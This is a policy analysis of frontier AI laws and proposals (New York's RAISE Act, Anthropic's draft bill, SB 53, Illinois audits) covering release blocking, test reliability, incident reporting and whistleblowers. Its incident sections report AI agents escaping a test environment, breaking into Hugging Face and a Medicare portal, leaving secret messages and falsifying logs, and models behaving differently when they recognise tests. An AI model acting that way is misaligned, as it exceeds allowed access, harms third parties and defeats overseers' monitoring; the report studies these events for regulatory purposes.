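In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases, but it never took effect. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

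The bill also defined "deploy" more broadly than California did. Its definition included using a model for anything except training or evaluating models or complying with the law. The ban would therefore have applied to a company's staff using an unreleased model to write ordinary business software.

The developer would have judged the risk itself before release, without needing an official's approval. The state's attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. The developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but it would have had to send the state only its safety protocol. The attorney general might therefore not have learned of a worrying test result until the model was public.

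Governor Kathy Hochul's redraft of the bill dropped the ban, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

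The amended Act replaces the ban with requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports, modelled on California's. It also adopts California's definition of "deploy", so internal use no longer counts as deployment. Its section on violations provides for civil penalties but no longer mentions injunctions.

In a new provision, the New York Legislature barred large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could complete it correctly and still release a very dangerous model.

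Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, reports this honestly, and releases the model because its framework allows it. The original Act would probably have made the release illegal, but it is probably lawful under the amended Act or SB 53. But the original Act never defined "unreasonable" risk, so a judge would have had to decide how much risk is too much, using tests that experts disagree about.

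### Anthropic's draft bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter models that pose significant catastrophic risks. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The text is confidential, but Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account.

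The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

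The draft is narrower than the framework it came from. One option in the framework would let an agency act when a model posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe, even if the risk was not imminent. The agency could also act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, chosen an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Requiring imminence could matter a great deal for biological weapons. If a model would help someone make a pathogen over a year, a company's lawyers could argue that the danger was not imminent on the day of release. Periodic evaluation might also miss a model that a company trained and released between assessments.

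Another weakness is that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. To address this, Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding, or having the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government stop risky deployments (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The law firm Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft as early and private (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

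Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework's thresholds make this less likely, since they exempt any developer that has less than $500 million in yearly AI revenue and spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research. But the draft would benefit Anthropic in another way, by stopping other agencies from suspending its models.

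### Other proposals in Congress

Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government would then not have to show that a model is dangerous before asking questions. Disagreements with Anthropic later put the deal on hold, according to unnamed sources in a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.

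Some advocates want the government to take a larger role. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent evaluation and government-set safety standards (ARI, 2026). Citing recent incidents, they argued that models need closer examination before companies deploy them, even internally.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and again to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would halt their development until the department was fully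 staffed and had written its safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. The halt could last years, because the department would have to recruit from a small pool of experts whom AI companies pay very well.

Both versions are in committee, and an executive order by President Trump rules out mandatory licensing before release. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into a final law.

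### How reliable the tests are

The power to block a release depends on being able to tell which models are dangerous. The available tests can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one.

A model may behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time.

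There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to such remarks, the model sometimes misbehaved more. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially about whether a model would deceive people or evade control.

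Tests can also underestimate what a model will be able to do later. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examined techniques such as better prompting and giving models tools. Most improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A model that passes a test in March could therefore be well above the same threshold by September without being retrained.

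Tests may also exaggerate the danger. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asks difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. This suggests that such a model could greatly help a novice, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found little sign of it in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

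The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that a moderate effect would have been easy to miss. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models are also much more capable. But a regulator who had blocked o3 because of its written score would have had little laboratory evidence to justify the decision.

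Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. On average it would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about six out of seven flagged models would be safe. If the flagged models were then given a second test with the same accuracy but independent errors, 1.28 dangerous models and 0.98 safe ones would still be flagged. A single bad result is therefore a better reason for a short delay and a closer look than for a permanent ban.

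### Delay, politics and expertise

Delaying a release costs money and keeps a useful model from people who need it. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software helps engineers repair them, though it also helps attackers. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks" (Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). American drug regulators aim to complete a standard review in about ten months. A review that long would be unworkable for AI companies that release a new model every few months, but the experience with GPT-4 suggests that a few days is too short to find some dangers.

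The power to block a release could also be used for political ends. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. Its 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". An American licence would have different criteria, but an official who can withhold permission for a safety reason can also withhold it to punish a company or extract a favour.

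This problem arose in the United States on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an export control directive telling Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the country (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic had to suspend the models and did not restore access until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Politico described the decision as the product of hurried phone calls between officials and company executives. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Without a public standard or a hearing, it is hard to rule out that the June order was retaliation, though the earlier ban doesn't prove it was.

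Opponents of blocking powers can cite this episode as an example of how governments use them. It is also a good argument for a statute, because the government blocked two models without one. A law could require officials to publish their reasons, treat equally capable models alike and persuade a judge. Anthropic's framework includes versions of the last two requirements.

A judge can check whether officials followed the rules but can't easily tell whether they understood the model. Amodei has proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, and aviation is a mixed precedent. Flying is extremely safe, but the agency relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that officials had not fully understood the flight-control software. AI regulators would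 probably depend on the companies even more, because there are few independent experts and the technology is newer.

Blocking a release would also not prevent harm that a model causes before release, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. A power to stop releases is most useful where a mistake would be permanent. If a company offers a model through its own servers, a regulator could allow the release, watch what happens and order changes later. Published weights can't be recalled, which justifies a longer review and a lower threshold for temporarily blocking their release.

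## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Frontier AI laws require companies to report incidents to regulators because companies know far more than governments about how their models fail. Drug manufacturers usually have a similar duty when a medicine injures patients, and the regulator can then warn doctors and look for the same problem in similar drugs. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such duties matter most for serious events that a company might prefer to keep quiet. According to the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems (2025), prompt reports also let authorities take corrective measures in time.

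A company can report only what it notices, and it may decide that an event doesn't have to be reported. The same laws therefore protect some employees who report concerns themselves.

### Deadlines and recipients

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, but they differ on when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report.

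| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
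| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |

New York's shorter deadline was a late change. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders got her to accept 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

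The European Commission's code gives its signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It makes sense to require faster reports of breaches than of deaths, because a breach is more likely to spread while the company is still investigating.

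Suppose an intruder tampers with the weights of a model that helps a hospital set drug doses, and a patient is injured. At noon on 3 March, the developer's engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe that the tampering caused the injury. They confirm it on 20 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by noon on 6 March. The European code also requires a report once there is reasonable suspicion, and the deadline would be 8 March because the tampering would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's deadline would be 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, which SB 53 doesn't make clear.

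The 24-hour deadline is less useful than it looks because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of that term's definition requires that someone has already been hurt. If an agent escaped and began interfering with a hospital's systems, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until the first patient was injured.

A short deadline also pulls staff away from containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the incident is over. The European code comes close to this, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause. MLex (2025) reports that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

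An American report can contain much less, as California's four-item form shows. After the Hugging Face hack, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice and whether there had been earlier warning signs. A company could fill in California's form correctly without giving any of these details. New York's new office may be able to close this gap, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it consider requiring more information after an incident.

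All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. Officials can share them with other parts of government, and each state must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Secrecy protects companies from thieves and competitors, but it also prevents outside experts from noticing when two companies make the same mistake.

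### Two incidents in 2026

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

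Two incidents in 2026 show how narrow this list is. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for something that would help them with the test. The break-in lasted several days, involved thousands of actions and reached accounts on several other online services, according to a California Assembly committee paper.

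| Kind of incident | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights accessed, with injury | No, because there was no known injury | No, for the same reason |
| Realised catastrophic harm | No, because the damage was far too small | No, for the same reason |
| Loss of control, with injury | No, because there was no known injury | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Probably not, on the public facts |

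To count as the second kind, an incident probably has to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by that scale. A lawyer might argue that the risk materialised in the Hugging Face hack even though the damage was small, since the definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which describes the hack well. A fall in the victim's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, however large, because the Act excludes lost equity value.

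The fourth kind has several conditions, and the developer has to report an incident only if it meets all of them. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company or had simply used every available means to complete their task. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, provided more evidence. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This looks much more like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring.

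The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and wasn't trying to get them to deceive it. The remaining condition is materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes some disaster a little more likely. But about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company without anyone telling them to, which fairly directly demonstrates one of the risks the Act names. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the hack, but the Act's wording is uncertain enough that a court might not penalise a company for disagreeing.

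California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, and his office's opinion doesn't bind a court.

The Medicare incident is a weaker candidate. The fourth definition requires deception of the developer, so an agent that only tricks a website doesn't meet it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) doesn't mention any deception of OpenAI. Access to a statistics portal is also weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

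The public learned about the July hack mainly because the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Had the incident qualified, New York's rule would have required a report by 24 July and California's by 5 August, even if OpenAI had discovered its agents' role only on the day of its announcement. The announcement came before both deadlines, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. The problem was that the hack didn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois have copied.

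Voluntary disclosure left gaps, however. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. The Australian government called the disclosure of the Medicare incident inadequate. If a developer's model attacks an organisation, none of the three American laws requires the developer to tell that organisation, even when it is a foreign government.

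### Near misses

The Australian government commissioned a Rapid Review of the Medicare incident and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Piper Alderman, the review recommends considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Both 2026 incidents would probably qualify, because neither category requires an injury. The review also recommends exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses.

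The government accepted the recommendations. It also proposes to make frontier companies report incidents rapidly, as one of six duties, but it hasn't defined an incident or said how quickly a company would have to report one.

Aviation shows why near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots about it, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

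The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and issues alerts about hazards. If the aviation regulator learns of a violation another way, it usually waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

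Legal protection can greatly increase reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network. The increase is strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting, but weaker evidence about safety, because the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

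AI companies could learn from one another in the same way. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. An early warning from one company might not have prevented the incidents at the others, but those companies would have known what to check for.

AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. A report from an airline pilot could have come from any of thousands of people, but only a few companies train frontier models, and their rivals could often guess which one a report was about. The incentives also differ, since a pilot who reports a near miss may have been in danger, while an AI company may mostly see a risk to its reputation.

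Australia is considering "limited use" protections, which restrict when the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosure against it. SB 53 has no similar protection, so a developer that reports an incident may be giving the state evidence that it broke its own safety framework. That gives developers good reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice.

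Such protection could let a reckless company escape punishment by confessing to everything. Lawmakers could avoid this by barring officials from using the report itself as evidence while letting them investigate the same events independently. They could also exclude deliberate violations from the protection, as aviation rules do. The Rapid Review seems to strike a similar balance, because it also recommends considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

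### How broad the definition should be

New York's RAISE Act originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. The version passed in June 2025 required developers to disclose any "safety incident" within 72 hours. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, this meant either a critical harm or an incident showing an increased risk of one. The bill's list included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, since a developer didn't have to establish deception. Legislators replaced it with California's definition in the 2026 amendments.

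The usual objection to a broad definition is that officials will receive too many trivial reports. European data protection law gives some idea of the volume. Organisations must report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 reports a day in the year to January 2025. An office that receives hundreds of reports about misaddressed emails may overlook a serious one.

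This objection is weaker for frontier AI because there are few developers. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and in one task per million an agent enters a system it shouldn't. The company would file 3,650 reports a year. If an official spent an hour on each, two full-time staff could read them all. Investigating a report would take much longer, but most wouldn't need it.

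A less obvious problem with a narrow definition is that developers may not know whether an incident meets it. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until somebody has investigated, yet under the current laws the duty to report depends on the answers. The public would already know about most events that met the other three definitions, because people would be dead or injured. SB 53 therefore provides the least information about the early warnings that a government would most like to have.

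A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible because the state would learn little about frontier models from a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list. But a legislature could exclude ordinary security breaches and still cover a model that breaks into another company on its own.

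OpenAI has proposed a version of this. In August, it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face hack would clearly qualify, and the Medicare incident might, depending on what the agent could have reached. An agent that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody might not qualify, even though that would be a typical near miss.

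Reporting effort should probably match the severity of the incident. A developer could send a short notice within 72 hours if a model escaped the company's control or harmed someone outside it, and list lesser events in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many incidents, partly because staff can then concentrate on fixing the problem first. They also want regulators to be able to revise the categories, since reports of a type of incident become less informative once everyone understands it.

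However an incident is defined, a developer's duty to report starts when it discovers one or learns certain facts, so a company that barely monitors its agents will have little to report. OpenAI's proposal would help because it would also require monitoring. The EU AI Act requires providers to track serious incidents, which also makes it harder for a company to benefit from not looking for them.

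### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about problems that nobody else will report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, forced to quit or given significantly different responsibilities.

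SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" or using a contract to silence one. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a salesperson or an engineer who works on the app's design. For this part of the Act, a critical safety incident also includes theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage, so a security engineer who guards the weights is more likely to qualify.

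SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists.

Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Three weeks later, the company dismisses her and blames budget cuts. In court, she must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it needn't be the main reason. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a considerably higher standard. The researcher therefore wins if the judge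 thinks the company's budget explanation is probably true but isn't firmly convinced.

A whistleblower can also recover her legal fees and ask for a temporary order before the case is decided. If she needs her salary, that order could matter more than eventual compensation. The judge must consider whether refusing it would make other employees afraid to speak up.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee can use it to report a concern held in good faith, and the company must send that employee monthly updates on its investigation. It must share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it can exclude any officer or director the employee has accused. This makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a warning. Employees may still be identifiable in practice, because only three or four people might know about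 a particular failed test.

SB 53 protects only employees, and its most important omission is contractors. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, and a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used almost the same wording. Under SB 53, a freelance biologist who tests a model for a developer may see the same evidence as the company's staff but have less protection if she reports it. This matters more as companies rely on outside specialists to find dangerous abilities.

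California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected violation of the law. It is less useful when a company does something dangerous but legal. SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, so an engineer outside the safety team might have no violation to report.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's definition of a covered employee and also protects reports to the state emergency agency. Its AI-specific provisions don't shift the burden of proof to the company as California's do, but they leave employees' rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act intact. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law already protects former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. That law covers reports of a substantial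 and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer hasn't broken the law. A freelance tester could therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

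## Independent audits

Audits bring an outsider into the company on a regular schedule, so they don't depend on a whistleblower noticing a problem and taking a personal risk to report it. Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. California legislators had considered an audit clause for SB 53 but dropped it.

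### Three things an auditor can check

People use "audit" to mean three different checks. Suppose the framework in the earlier example, which promises 200 hours of testing by outside biologists, also commits the company to withhold any model that helps more than 40 percent of novices complete a weapons-related task.

| What the auditor checks | How | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company followed its framework | Count the hours and compare the test result with the 40 percent limit | The company kept its promises |
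| Whether the framework is adequate | Judge whether 200 hours is enough and 40 percent is low enough | The promises were worth making |
| Whether the model is safe | Test the model and its safeguards directly | This model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

A company can pass one check and fail another. It could stay within a 95 percent limit and still release an alarming model, or skip the biologists' tests on a model that turns out to be harmless.

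Illinois requires an annual audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section contains the duties to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would look at incidents only to check whether the company had handled them according to its framework.

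The auditor has little power to criticise a weak framework. It could object if the framework omitted one of the ten required subjects, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. The auditor's recommendations cover how the company ensures compliance, not whether a 40 percent limit is sensible.

The Act doesn't require auditors to test the model either, although the ban on false statements may lead them to look at test results. If a developer has told the public that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the auditor has to judge whether that is misleading. The auditor might confirm only that the developer ran the tests it cited, or might examine whether those tests support the claim. The Act leaves this choice open, and it could greatly affect what the audits find.

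### How the Illinois audit works

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

Each large frontier developer chooses its own auditor, and the state doesn't examine or license auditors. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

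Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract between the two firms may not. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, or an auditor's staff to wait before taking jobs at a company they audited.

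The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies. "Materials" plainly includes documents and probably includes computer logs, but the Act doesn't mention interviewing engineers or running the model. A developer that wanted a quick audit could refuse both and argue that the documents were enough.

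The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the requirements
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed
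- the lead auditor's signature.

The word "substantially" allows for small lapses. A company that did 195 of its 200 promised hours would probably pass, while one that did 20 would not.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The state could therefore see no more than the public does. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

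### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

Law firms summarise the timetable slightly differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the state disclosure and whistleblower duties in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law takes effect in 2027, but that "certain obligations", including the audit, apply a year later.

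The Illinois General Assembly made the Act effective on 1 January 2027 and set a later start only for the framework and the audit. Everything else, including the reports, starts in 2027.

| Duty in Illinois | Start |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay the state's fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish transparency reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
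| Send summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Avoid false statements and protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Have an annual independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer if that is later |

From 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, but it won't require the developer to have a framework until a year later. A developer that already has one because of California's law would probably have to summarise the assessments it made under that framework.

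The 90 days help companies that grow into the upper tier. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty begins on 1 April.

The first published audits may take a while to appear. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the developer has 30 days to publish the report after receiving it. A company that hired its auditor in late 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029. An audit in January 2028 would come sooner but would not be very useful, because the company would have been required to follow its framework for only a few days.

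### California's verifiers and its auditor registry

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The bills regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to have an audit.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on its findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival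 AI companies.

Using an approved verifier brings almost no legal advantage, although the bill originally offered a very large one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the successive versions. The earliest AI version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified its model at the time. Legislators then weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit that meets a standard identified by the agency is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

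A court would probably have been willing to consider a competent audit anyway. The provision also depends on the standard that the auditor followed, so an approved verifier's status adds no weight to its audit. This weakens the incentive to volunteer for an audit. But the original defence would have been bad for victims if certifiers had been lenient, because one wrong certificate could have defeated many valid claims.

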